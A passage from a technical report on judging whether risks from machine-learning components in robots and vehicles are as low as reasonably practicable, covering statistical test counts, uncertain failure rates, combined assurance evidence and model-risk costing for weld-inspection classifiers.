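An ALARP judgement can become out of date even if the component stays the same. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a reassessment after changes to the system, its assumptions or its environment, and after changes caused by ageing. It also notes that a decision may change because new technology becomes available, ideas of best practice shift, or people value reducing the risk differently. For the shuttle, a new school on the route or a newly discovered type of error would be a reason to reassess. A software repair might be another, since the study for ONR advises developers who fix a bug in their training software to investigate whether they should retrain the model.

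Better models appear so often that an operator cannot reopen the whole case for each one. It can work out in advance how large an improvement would matter. Let *H* be the yearly harm from missed pedestrians, *T* the remaining years of service, *C* the cost of adopting a new model, including retesting, and *D* the disproportion factor. The operator must adopt a model that removes a fraction *r* of the harm, without adding any elsewhere, if

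*r* ≥ *C* / (*D* × *H* × *T*)

Suppose *C* is £36,000, *D* is 2 and *H* is £18,000, as in the high setting above. With five years left, the operator has to adopt any model that prevents at least 20% of the harm. With one year left, that requirement applies only to a model that prevents all of it. If twenty shuttles share the detector and the cost stays the same, the five-year threshold falls to 1%, so the operator of a large fleet should expect to consider often whether to adopt a new model. The operator can get a first indication of *r* on this route by running the new model on recordings it already has, since a developer's published score does not show what *r* would be there.

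When a standards body raises a standard, HSE expects owners of existing plant to check whether they can meet it, and to upgrade if that is reasonably practicable. HSE accepts that an old plant may remain more dangerous than a new one, partly because new equipment is expensive to retrofit. This reason is weaker for a learned component, which engineers may be able to replace with a software update. Most of the cost is then in testing the new version.

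An operator that installs a better detector may want to remove the second sensor. HSE allows duty holders to relax a measure if the risks remain ALARP, but in a note for inspectors, since withdrawn, it expected this to be exceptional. Its examples were new evidence that a substance was far less toxic than people had thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk. A much better detector might be comparable, but only if the evidence for it is equally strong.

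The sensor may also be worth keeping even if it would no longer be worth buying. Suppose it costs £30,000, lasts ten years and needs £3,000 of upkeep a year, for a total of £6,000 a year. With the new detector in place, it prevents only £2,000 of harm a year. An operator without the sensor could refuse to buy it, because the cost is 3 times the harm prevented and the factor is 2. An operator that already has the sensor would save only the £3,000 upkeep by removing it. That saving is 1.5 times the harm prevented, which is below the factor, so the operator has to keep it.

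The £2,000 is also the least certain number in the calculation, because it depends on how often the new detector misses people whom the sensor would have caught. The operator can measure this by running both together for a time and recording each person the sensor catches and the detector misses. If the evidence supports removing the sensor, the Ministry of Defence's procedure would require the operator to consider any new risks and update the safety case before running the shuttle without it.

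## What testing can show about the failure rate

Every calculation for the robot and the shuttle used a failure rate that somebody had already estimated. The developers of a real component have to infer the rate from a limited number of tests, and dangerous failures may be so rare that none occurs during testing. Testing without a dangerous failure supports only an upper limit on the rate, not a rate of zero, and this limit falls as the number of failure-free tests grows.

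### Counting failure-free tests

Let *p* be the highest failure rate the developers can accept. A component whose true rate was exactly *p* would pass one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developers need enough tests to make such a lucky run unlikely. If they want a confidence level *CL*, the condition is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *CL*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

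*n* ≥ ln(1 − *CL*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 0.002 and a confidence level of 0.9999, this is 9.2103 / 0.002002 = 4,600.6, so the developers need 4,601 tests without a failure. For a limit of one in a million at 95% confidence, they need about 3 million. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula. At 95% confidence, it gives 29, 299 and 2,995 tests without a failure for limits of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

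The warehouse robot had a target of one false report in 50,000 cases. To show with 99.99% confidence that it met this target, its developers would need about 460,500 cases without a false report, which is more than nine years of encounters for one robot.

A confidence level of 99.99% means that a component whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 1 time in 10,000. It is not the probability that this component is good enough. That probability also depends on how good the component was likely to be before testing.

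Requiring zero failures can reject good components. A component with a true failure rate of 0.001, half the limit, has only a 1% chance of completing 4,601 tests without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore bases the number of tests on two risks, passing a bad component and rejecting a good one. A larger test can allow some failures. With 100,000 tests, for instance, the developers can claim a limit of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence if they see fewer than 149 failures. The component with a rate of 0.001 would fail about 100 times and almost certainly pass.

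The number of tests required also depends on the statistical method. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to be from its true value, and acknowledges that it is very conservative. For a test with no failures, a failure-rate limit of 0.002 and 99.99% confidence, it requires about 1.15 million tests instead of 4,601. Developers have no reason to use it when each test either passes or fails, and relying on it could lead them to abandon a component that was safe enough.

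### What one failure does

If one test fails, the developers have to work out how likely a bad component would be to fail at most once. The condition becomes

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *CL*

With one failure in 4,601 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.002 to about 0.00255. To still claim 0.002, the developers would have needed 5,873 tests with no second failure. Claiming a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 3.0 million tests with no failures, or 4.7 million with one. The developers should decide how many failures to allow before they start testing. If they extend the test whenever it goes badly, a bad component will pass more often than the confidence level implies.

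*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts by assuming that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updates that distribution with the test results. The average of the updated distribution, which serves as the best estimate of the failure rate, is (failures + 1) / (tests + 2). For 4,601 tests, this is 0.00022 with no failures and 0.00043 with one. A single failure therefore doubles the best estimate, but it raises the upper limit on the failure rate by only about 28%.

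A failure during testing can weaken a safety argument far more if the argument also relies on evidence from before the tests. An assessor may be fairly confident in a component because of how its developers built it, but unable to say exactly how likely each possible failure rate is. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore considers every set of prior beliefs consistent with what the assessor can justify, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the tests.

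*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies this method to a monitor that allows or blocks a vehicle's next move. A hypothetical assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor is wrong less than about once in 9 billion decisions. After enough error-free decisions, she reaches the 95% confidence she requires that the monitor meets a looser limit. The monitor then fails once. If the log records only that it failed, a finite number of further error-free decisions restores her confidence. If the log also shows the type of failure, such as a false alarm, her confidence may drop permanently to zero. This happens if she has no evidence that a reliable monitor would ever raise a false alarm, because a single false alarm could then mean that the monitor is unreliable.

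The assessor with the vaguer log reaches the more favourable conclusion, which Salako and Muhammad consider dangerously optimistic. An assessor can avoid the permanent loss of confidence by justifying a minimum rate, even a tiny one, for each type of failure. The drop to zero is an extreme result of considering the worst possible prior beliefs, but it is still a good reason to record the type of every failure.

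### Five assumptions

The formula for failure-free tests is valid only if the developers draw the tests from real use, the cases are independent and the labels are correct. To apply the result later, they also have to assume that neither the component nor its environment has changed. All five assumptions are doubtful for a learned component.

Tests drawn from real use have to match the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in service. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can fully characterise this profile for something as complex as automated driving, so a measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use. The failure rate can depend as much on the mix of inputs as on the component. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites results for an older language model,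 GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user with nine tasks like the first test for every one like the second would get about 13% wrong answers, and a user with equal numbers of each would get about 27%.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found a similar problem in a detector trained on driving images. The detector found 65.3% of the 24,650 people in their test images, but only 5 of the 22 who appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. These figures are for single images, and a vehicle usually gets several chances to detect someone. If 30% of the pedestrians a shuttle met were in such fog (an invented share), the detector would find about 52% of all pedestrians per image.

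Herd and colleagues therefore estimate performance separately for each combination of weather and time of day, and weight the results by how often each combination occurs. The overall figure stays at 65.3%, but its uncertainty on their measure is about 21 times as large, partly because so few images show fog. They would either keep the vehicle out of fog at dawn and dusk or collect more data. Restricting the vehicle seems better until they have the data, because 17 misses out of 22 already suggest that the detector does badly in those conditions. Their method also depends on sorting the images correctly. When they deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the fog estimate improved noticeably.

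The weights are uncertain if the developers have few records of actual use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns groups of language models working together, gives a range for how often each kind of task occurs and carries that uncertainty into the final reliability claim. A shuttle operator with one winter of weather records could do the same for each kind of weather.

Independence fails most obviously with video. Suppose 4,601 frames show only 100 pedestrians, and the detector finds each person either in every frame or in none. The developers then have only 100 independent tests. If the detector passes them all, the developers can claim with 99.99% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.088, or 1 in 11. Testing one encounter at a time helps, but encounters on the same street on the same evening may still resemble each other. Salako and Muhammad accept that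 successive decisions by one vehicle are at best approximately independent.

Labels are hard to get right even when people watch the component in service. If the shuttle brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking was not necessarily needed. As Salako and Muhammad explain, engineers have to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation, and the answer depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume that all such judgements are right.

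Retraining replaces the component that the developers tested. They can carry over some of the earlier evidence if they can argue that the new version is no worse, and Salako and Muhammad cite methods for this. Otherwise they have to start testing again from zero. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. At 95% confidence, a version whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the developers submit 20 such versions, each to fresh tests, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

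The environment can change while the component stays the same. A council may redesign its road signs, or electric scooters may become common on a route whose test images showed none. The old test results remain accurate for the earlier conditions, but the developers cannot tell from them how much the failure rate has changed.

### Combining test results with other evidence

Developers can include some of these doubts in the calculation. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, do this for the target half of the two-claim argument described earlier. Their example is a component that detects stop signs on public roads in Germany. Missing a sign is a safety-related failure, and it becomes a safety violation only if the component also gives no warning that its output may be wrong.

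| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p_target | Highest acceptable probability of a safety violation | 0.002 |
| p_unsafe | Actual probability of a safety violation | Unknown |
| p_testSRF | Upper limit on the probability of a safety-related failure inside the operating domain, from testing | To be found |
| p_OOS | Probability that the vehicle uses the component outside its operating domain | 0.0005 |
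| p_detectSRF | Lower limit on the share of safety-related failures that a monitor detects | 0.30 |
| p_detectOOS | Share of out-of-domain uses that the vehicle detects | 0.495 |
| p_lf | Probability that a test image has the wrong label | 0.001 |

The combined formula, which holds with confidence *CL* (0.9999 in the example), is

p_unsafe ≤ p_testSRF × (1 − p_OOS − p_detectSRF) + p_OOS × (1 − p_detectOOS)

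The first product covers failures that the monitor does not catch inside the operating domain. The second covers use outside the domain, such as when the car crosses into France. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there unless the vehicle detects the problem.

Wrong labels affect p_testSRF. An image that is hard to label is probably also hard for the component, so the label and the component's output may both be wrong for the same image. Kläs and colleagues cautiously assume that every wrong label hides a real failure, and therefore add p_lf to the limit from the labelled test images.

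Suppose the tests support a limit of 0.0014 (an invented result). Adding 0.001 for wrong labels makes p_testSRF 0.0024, and

p_unsafe ≤ 0.0024 × (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30) + 0.0005 × (1 − 0.495) ≈ 0.0017 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.0019

The component just meets its target. The next table gives the highest acceptable test limit as each kind of evidence is added.

| Evidence included | Limit with perfect labels | Limit with 1 label in 1,000 wrong |
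|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Adding use outside the domain | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Adding the failure monitor | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Adding detection of out-of-domain use | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

A developer with a test limit of 0.0014 and imperfect labels cannot support the claim from testing alone, but can with the monitor and the out-of-domain check. Kläs and colleagues see this as one advantage of their approach. The other is that it accounts for wrong labels and changed conditions, since developers who leave these out may overestimate safety.

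The formula is slightly too optimistic because it assumes the monitor can catch failures even when the vehicle is outside the domain. Correcting this changes the result by less than one in a million, and several of the inputs affect the result much more.

The monitor's detection rate of 0.30 is the lower limit, at 99.99% confidence, from an assumed test in which it caught 85 of about 200 failures (42.5%). The developers measure detection on images that the component got wrong, so they need not assume that the monitor and the component fail independently. Where such evidence is missing, *R-BED* assumes only that two safeguards fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails. But a good component leaves few failures on which to measure detection. If testing had produced 20 failures and the monitor had caught 9, a similar share, the lower limit would be only about 0.11.

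The formula also leaves out false warnings. A monitor that warned about every image would catch every failure and meet the target, but the car would stop so often that it would hardly move. An ALARP argument has to account for these unnecessary stops.

Experts have to estimate p_OOS, partly from records of where vehicles go and how often signs change. Kläs and colleagues model it as growing over time, so the safety claim holds only for a limited time. In their worked example, the component misses its target once p_OOS exceeds about 0.00064.

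They count a check for out-of-domain use only if its effect can be measured. They assume that half of such use happens outside Germany and that the car's satellite position reveals 99% of that half, so the share detected is 0.495. They recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar images as a last line of defence but doubt that anyone can justify a detection rate for them, since that would require a representative sample of unfamiliar images. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes how SafeML, a method that compares an image's pixel statistics with those of the training images, flagged images that a classifier had misread. To use SafeML in the formula, developers would still need to know what share of all out-of-domain images it catches.

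Wrong labels can make a strict target impossible to demonstrate. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and the developers testing 100,000 images rely on testing alone, the number of missed signs must be below 64, instead of the 149 otherwise allowed. If two labels in 1,000 were wrong, no number of tests would be enough. The robot's target of 1 in 50,000 would require fewer than one wrong label in 50,000, and people may disagree more often than that about whether someone in a recording gave way. Kläs and colleagues considered using an ALARP argument for data quality instead, but that works only if reasonably practicable checking makes the errors negligible. In their experience, making them negligible would require far more spending than is reasonably practicable for most projects.

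### Dividing the input space

An ordinary test covers one image at a time and leaves out the many slightly different images that a camera might have recorded instead. Dong and colleagues try to include these. They estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next random input wrong, in four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into small regions, so small that every input in a region should have the same correct label.
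2. Estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each region.
3. Try random inputs within each region and count the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each region's share of errors by its probability of occurring, and add up the results.

If Opᵢ is the probability of region *i* and λᵢ its share of errors, the overall failure rate is

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

In a hypothetical example, 90% of a detector's inputs are clear images with an error rate of 0.1%, 9% are rainy images with an error rate of 1%, and 1% are foggy images with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.002 = 0.0038, or 0.38%, and more than half of it comes from the foggy images.

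Dong and colleagues first try the method on points in a square, each with one of two labels. Points with different labels are at least 0.004013 apart in the data, so the team divides the square into 62,500 regions, each 0.004 wide. They estimate how often inputs fall in each region by smoothing the pattern of observed points. If a region contains no labelled point, they take the classifier's majority answer there as correct. If a region contains points with different labels, they cautiously count the whole region as wrong.

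The estimated failure rate is 0.004891, with a reported upper limit of 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence. The limit is calculated as the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the estimate's variance, which is listed as 0.000004. Those figures give a limit of about 0.0088, so either the listed variance is a standard deviation or the square root was left out of the calculation.

Images have too many possible regions to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues use shortcuts. They compress the images into a few numbers before estimating how often each kind occurs, then sample regions around existing images and take a weighted average. The table compares their estimates with ordinary test errors for two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). Adversarial training means training the classifier on images altered to mislead it.

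| Classifier | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 2.35% | 0.05% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.02% |
| Photographs, normal training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

If the test images represent real use, the test error already estimates the same probability as Dong and colleagues' method, although they regard their estimate as more informative because it also covers robustness to small changes. For the normally trained digit classifier, the two figures differ by a factor of 50, so at least one must be badly wrong as an estimate of failures in use. The low figure may partly reflect regions around the classifier's training images. The high figure for photographs probably reflects random pixel changes that few cameras would produce. The method therefore seems more useful for finding fragile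 regions than for showing that a component meets a target.

Dong and colleagues' larger case studies support the same conclusion. In a simulated water tank, an underwater robot had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and a gas canister. Adversarial training lowered the detector's average precision (a score that combines missed objects and false detections) from 0.92 to 0.85 in testing, but it also lowered the estimated failure rate. On a real ground robot that looked for five traffic signs, the same training lowered average precision from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn that the training may have made this detector less reliable overall. They plot the failure estimates for both robots as curves and do not compare them with failures in service.

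They also tested a decision tree that uses 11 facts about a cancer patient to predict how severe COVID-19 will be. Their estimate agreed with one from 100,000 ordinary random samples. The agreement is a useful check on the arithmetic, but both methods used the same artificial variations in the patient data, so it does not show that those variations are realistic.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits. They note that developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of object instead of the mix found in use, and that it is hard to justify treating the regions' estimates as independent. If errors in neighbouring regions tend to occur together, the true uncertainty is greater than the calculated one. They also say that the classifier's majority answer is a poor guide where the classifier performs very badly. The method would record no errors in a region where the classifier is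 always wrong and there are no labelled images.

### Where ALARP enters the safety-case template

Dong and colleagues build their estimate into a template for a whole safety case, adapted from the one by Bloomfield and colleagues. Slightly reworded, the relevant part is:

- The system is acceptably safe.
  - The system's safety requirements are sufficient, because they are well defined, complete and valid under a risk acceptance principle such as ALARP.
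  - The system satisfies those requirements.
    - The classifier's failure rate is below its required limit, with a stated confidence.
      - The four steps of the estimate are sound.

For the underwater robot, engineers begin with the flow of data between its parts and ask what would happen if a value were wrong or late. A misclassified object could lead the robot to plan a bad path and come too close to a pipeline. The engineers put these chains of events into a fault tree and work down from the tolerable probability of failing to keep a safe distance to a limit on misclassification. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the tolerable probability on how well human divers or remote operators do the job, but found little historical data on their performance.

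Dong and colleagues allow ALARP as one of several principles for validating the requirements, but they give it no separate place in the argument about the classifier. A developer who wants to claim ALARP therefore has to justify the limit itself or add a separate claim about the component, as with the 95% requirement for Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign detector. Dong and colleagues mention ALARP once more in their list of unsolved problems, where they ask how developers should reduce the risk from the rare inputs that still mislead a classifier.

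## Judging reasonable practicability when the failure rate is poorly known

Testing usually leaves developers with a range of possible failure rates, but they must decide which further safety measures to buy. Most measures prevent harm in proportion to the failure rate, so if the highest plausible rate is a hundred times the lowest, the benefit of such a measure is uncertain by the same factor. Developers could assume the highest plausible rate, use an average, raise the disproportion factor, look for measures that are worth buying at any plausible failure rate, or pay for more tests. These approaches can lead to different decisions about the same measure.

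### A sensor for a fleet of robots

All the figures for this fleet are invented. Its robots make 1 million safety-critical detections a year. A false detection kills a worker 1 time in 1,000, and 50 workers share the risk equally. For £100,000 the operator could fit a sensor that would halve the rate of false detections for 10 years. The operator values each death prevented at £2 million and leaves out injuries.

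If *p* is the failure rate, the fleet kills 1,000,000 × *p* × 0.001 = 1,000*p* workers a year on average. Without discounting (giving less weight to later years), the benefit of the sensor is

*B* = 1,000*p* × 0.5 × 10 × £2,000,000 = £10 billion × *p*

and each worker's yearly risk of death is 1,000*p* / 50 = 20*p*.

Suppose the detector has passed 30,000 independent tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, its failure rate is then below about 1 in 10,000. The engineers doubt that any detector of this kind could have a failure rate below 1 in a million, so they use that as the lower end of the range.

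| | If the rate is 1 in a million | If the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Benefit of the sensor | £10,000 | £1 million |
| Cost / benefit | 10 | 0.1 |
| Decision with a disproportion factor of 3 | May refuse | Must buy |
| Each worker's yearly risk | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 1,000 |

At the bottom of the range, the operator need not fit the sensor, and each worker's risk is well below the upper tolerability limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. At the top of the range, the value of the harm the sensor prevents is ten times its cost, and each worker's risk is twice the limit. Fitting the sensor would only bring that risk down to the limit, so the operator would need other measures as well.

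Even the highest failure rate in this range is respectable by engineering standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) lists the safety integrity levels that engineers use to grade protective systems, and the strictest level allows at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The fleet is still dangerous at that rate because it relies on the detector a million times a year.

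With a factor of 3, the decision changes at a failure rate of about 3.3 in a million, where the sensor's cost is three times its benefit. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, the operator would need about 900,000 failure-free tests, thirty times as many as it has run. A detector with a true failure rate of 1 in a million would have only a 41% chance of passing them all. So even an operator who is right to refuse the sensor probably could not prove it by failure-free testing.

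The value of a life matters much less here. If a life is valued at £1.65 million, a 2008 figure from HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, the decision changes at 4.0 in a million instead of 3.3.

### Assuming the worst plausible rate

A cautious operator would base the decision on the top of the range and buy the sensor. Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020), in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, draw a risk estimate with a window of uncertainty around it, and say that safety is concerned with the higher part of the window, which may extend into the unacceptable region. The window's width depends on the analysts' competence, the rigour of their methods and the limits of their tools, as well as the amount of data they have. The fleet's limit of 1 in 10,000 accounts only for the chance of a lucky test result. If the test recordings were easier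 than real aisles, or if somebody could deliberately fool the detector, the true rate might be above that limit.

Workers die if the operator underestimates the rate, and the operator has the legal burden of proof, so it seems fair to resolve doubt about the rate against the operator. This rule also gives the operator a reason to test, because each further failure-free test lowers the rate it has to assume.

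But the "worst plausible" rate depends on the chosen confidence level. At 99.99% confidence, the same 30,000 tests only support a limit of about 3 in 10,000, which triples the sensor's estimated benefit and raises each worker's estimated risk to 6 in 1,000. If the operator had run only 1,000 tests, the limit at 95% confidence would be 3 in 1,000. The sensor would appear to prevent £30 million of harm, and the operator would have to pay up to £90 million for it.

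The rule can also make people less safe if a measure adds a risk of its own. Suppose the sensor makes the robots stop suddenly, and good records from similar robots suggest that these stops would cause £300,000 of harm over ten years. With the detector's failure rate at the top of the range, the sensor prevents a net £700,000 of harm. If the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000, the sensor causes more harm than it prevents. An operator that assumed the worst about the detector would install the sensor anyway, just as the exaggerated fire risk misled the submarine designers in an earlier section.

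The worst plausible rate is better suited to checking the tolerability limit, because that check does not weigh one risk against another and the operator should not expose workers to a risk that may well be unacceptable. To show with 95% confidence that each worker's risk without the sensor is below the limit, the operator needs about 60,000 failure-free tests, which is far more achievable than the 900,000 needed to justify refusing the sensor.

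### Taking the average rate

Cost-benefit analysis normally uses expected harm, which means averaging over the possible failure rates. To do this, the operator has to decide how likely each rate is. If it spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a rate between 1 and 10 in a million is as likely as one between 10 and 100 in a million, the average is

(0.0001 − 0.000001) / ln(100) ≈ 0.0000215

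or about 2.1 in 100,000. The benefit of the sensor is then about £215,000 and the ratio is 0.47, so the operator has to buy it even with a factor of 1.

The average is about twice the middle of the range, 1 in 100,000, because the high rates contribute most of the expected harm. For the same reason, the bottom of the range affects the benefit much less than the top does. Extending the range down to 1 in 100 million would reduce the benefit to £109,000, whereas extending it up to 1 in 1,000 would raise the benefit to £1.4 million. Engineers who use the average should therefore put most of their effort into justifying the top of the range.

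An operator that uses averages treats all its risks alike, and so avoids the mistake with the sudden stops. With an average rate of 2.1 in 100,000, the sensor would prevent £215,000 of harm but cause £300,000, so the operator would leave it out.

The weakness is that nobody can check the shape of the distribution. If the operator spreads the probability evenly on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one, the average rate rises to about 5 in 100,000 and the benefit to £505,000. The operator has to buy the sensor either way, but the choice of scale affects whether the risk is tolerable. Each worker's average risk is 4.3 in 10,000 with the logarithmic spread and just over the limit of 1 in 1,000 with the linear one. Even with the logarithmic spread, there is a 15% chance that the true risk is above the limit. A worker could reasonably object if the operator knew this and reported only the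 average.

### Raising the disproportion factor

HSE gives imprecise risk estimates as one reason for using a disproportion factor above 1, so an operator with a very uncertain failure rate might use a higher factor. Raising the factor from 3 to 10 lowers the rate at which the decision changes from 3.3 in a million to 1 in a million, the bottom of the range. The operator then has to buy the sensor wherever in the range the true rate lies.

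This rule is attractive because it lets the operator keep a single central estimate. At an estimate of 1 in 100,000, the sensor prevents £100,000 of harm. Since the true rate could be ten times higher, the operator raises the factor from 3 to 30 and has to pay up to £3 million for the sensor. Keeping the factor at 3 and assuming the highest rate would give the same figure, so raising the factor in proportion to the uncertainty is equivalent to the worst-case rule. It is also harder to review, because a reader who sees a factor of 30 cannot tell how much of it reflects poor knowledge and how much reflects the priority the law gives to safety.

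The factor should also rise with the risk. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance, assessors could raise it further for a site near a hospital, or near many children or elderly people, because these groups are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable to the hazard.

If the factor depends on the risk, and the risk on an unknown failure rate, the operator does not know which factor to use. A fairly low factor would do at the bottom of the fleet's range, but at the top the risk is intolerable and no factor applies. Using a higher factor also does not show that the workers' risk is below the limit.

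### Choosing without a rate

Some decisions do not depend on the failure rate. The operator must follow recognised good practice where it exists, and HSE repeated in its guidance that this duty holds "irrespective of situation based risk estimates".

Other measures are worth adopting at every plausible failure rate. Suppose driving the robots more slowly would cut the chance that a false detection kills someone from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and would cost £20,000 in lost production over ten years. The lower speed would prevent as much harm as the sensor at a fifth of the cost, whatever the failure rate. Even at 1 in a million, the bottom of the range, its cost would be only twice its benefit, so the operator would have to adopt it. More testing could change that only by showing that the rate was even lower.

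The operator can therefore rank the lower speed above the sensor without knowing the rate, but the ranking does not settle whether to buy the sensor as well. At the lower speed each false detection does half as much harm, which halves the sensor's benefit, so the decision changes at a rate of about 6.7 in a million. At the average rate, the sensor prevents about £107,000 of harm. It is still worth buying, with a ratio of 0.93, but the operator cannot reach that conclusion without estimating the rate.

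Ranking also fails if the order of the options depends on the failure rate. A painted walkway might prevent £50,000 of harm from forklift trucks however well the detector works. It would prevent more harm than the sensor only if the detector is very reliable.

### If the sensor's effectiveness is uncertain too

The calculations so far assume that the sensor halves the false detections, but the operator may know no more about the sensor than about the detector. If the sensor removes a fraction *e* of the false detections, its benefit at the original speed is

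*B* = £20 billion × *p* × *e*

If the sensor removes only a tenth of them, the decision changes at a rate of 1.7 in 100,000, five times the earlier figure. At the average rate, the benefit is £43,000 and the ratio of cost to benefit is 2.3, so an operator using a disproportion factor of 3 still has to buy the sensor. The operator may refuse only if the sensor removes less than about 8%.

The cautious estimate of *e* depends on the question. An operator that wants to be sure of buying every worthwhile measure should assume that the sensor works well, but it should assume that the sensor works badly when claiming that the remaining risk is tolerable. If it uses one estimate for both questions, one of the answers will not be conservative.

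The two uncertainties may also be linked. If the detector's failure rate is high because dust obscures the workers, the same dust may blind the sensor, making it least effective in the conditions where the detector tends to fail. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average effectiveness would then overstate the benefit. The operator could measure the sensor's effectiveness on the detector's own false detections, but there may be too few of them, as with the stop-sign monitor.

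### Paying for information first

More testing may help when a decision depends on an unknown failure rate, but tests also cost money. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Domenic Di Francesco and four colleagues (he and two of the others are affiliated with HSE) propose a way to decide how much testing is worth buying. They borrow the idea of model risk from banking, where regulators tightened control of complex models after the 2008 financial crisis.

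**Model risk.** Di Francesco and colleagues define a model's risk as the expected cost of using it. For each true situation *s* and each possible output *o*, they multiply the probability of the situation, the probability of the output in that situation and the resulting cost, and then add up the results:

*R* = Σ Pr(*s*) × Pr(*o* | *s*) × cost(*s*, *o*)

A model whose output nobody uses carries no risk beyond the money spent developing it, so the analyst must first establish which decisions depend on the model. The existing method also carries risk, and the best choice is the method with the lowest total risk, counting benefits as negative costs.

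Di Francesco and colleagues apply this to radiographs (X-ray images) of welds. They trained an image classifier to sort the radiographs into four classes: undamaged, cracked, porous (containing gas bubbles) and lacking penetration (the weld metal does not fill the joint). It misclassified 15 of 246 test images. It labelled 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous welds as undamaged, but correctly classified all 60 welds that lacked penetration.

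An inspection costs £350 and repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. A weld failure caused by an unrepaired lack of penetration costs about £50,000 in three cases out of four and much more in the rest, for an average of £97,500. Failures caused by unrepaired cracks cost half as much, and those caused by porosity a tenth as much. The table compares an inspector who never makes a mistake, the classifier alone, and a hybrid in which the inspector checks every weld that the classifier labels as cracked or lacking penetration.

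| True state of the weld | Inspector | Classifier alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lacking penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid has the lowest expected cost for undamaged welds and the inspector has the lowest for every kind of damage, so the choice depends on the proportion of welds that are undamaged. If the only defects are cracks, the hybrid has the lowest expected cost overall once more than 87.2% of welds are undamaged. If the three defects are equally common, the threshold is about 84.5%.

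The classifier never missed a lack of penetration in testing, yet using it alone costs £1,152 more per weld than using the inspector. Di Francesco and colleagues start by assuming that every set of error probabilities is equally likely. This in effect adds one imaginary image to each of the four possible outputs, so 0 misses in 60 becomes 1 in 64. The imaginary miss accounts for about £1,520 of the classifier's £4,502 cost per weld. A different starting assumption could make the classifier look cheaper than the inspector. On their figures, it would also look cheaper if it classified about 210 more of these radiographs without an error.

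Assuming a perfect inspector has a similar influence. Di Francesco and colleagues accept that this assumption is unrealistic, but chose it to set the hardest benchmark for the classifier to beat. If the inspector missed more than about 1.2% of the welds that lacked penetration, using the classifier alone would be cheaper for those welds.

Di Francesco and colleagues calculate the most that further testing of a classifier could be worth. They first find the method with the lowest expected cost on present knowledge. They then suppose the classifier's error rates are known exactly, choose the cheapest method for each possible set of rates, and average the costs. The difference between this average and the first method's expected cost is the value of perfect information. It is zero for undamaged welds, because learning the error rates is unlikely to change the choice. It is highest for lack of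 penetration, at £5,107 for 100 radiographs, because the methods have similar costs. Testing should therefore concentrate on results that could change a decision, which are not necessarily the most uncertain ones.

They also examined how the classifier reaches its answers. They altered an image showing a lack of penetration until the classifier classified it as undamaged, and the altered areas included the dark line where weld metal was missing. A map of the most influential pixels highlighted the same line. This is some evidence that the classifier relies on the right feature, but it is not used in the cost calculation.

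Di Francesco and colleagues say that a model risk is ALARP when further verification would cost more than its benefit. This criterion differs from the British test in three ways.

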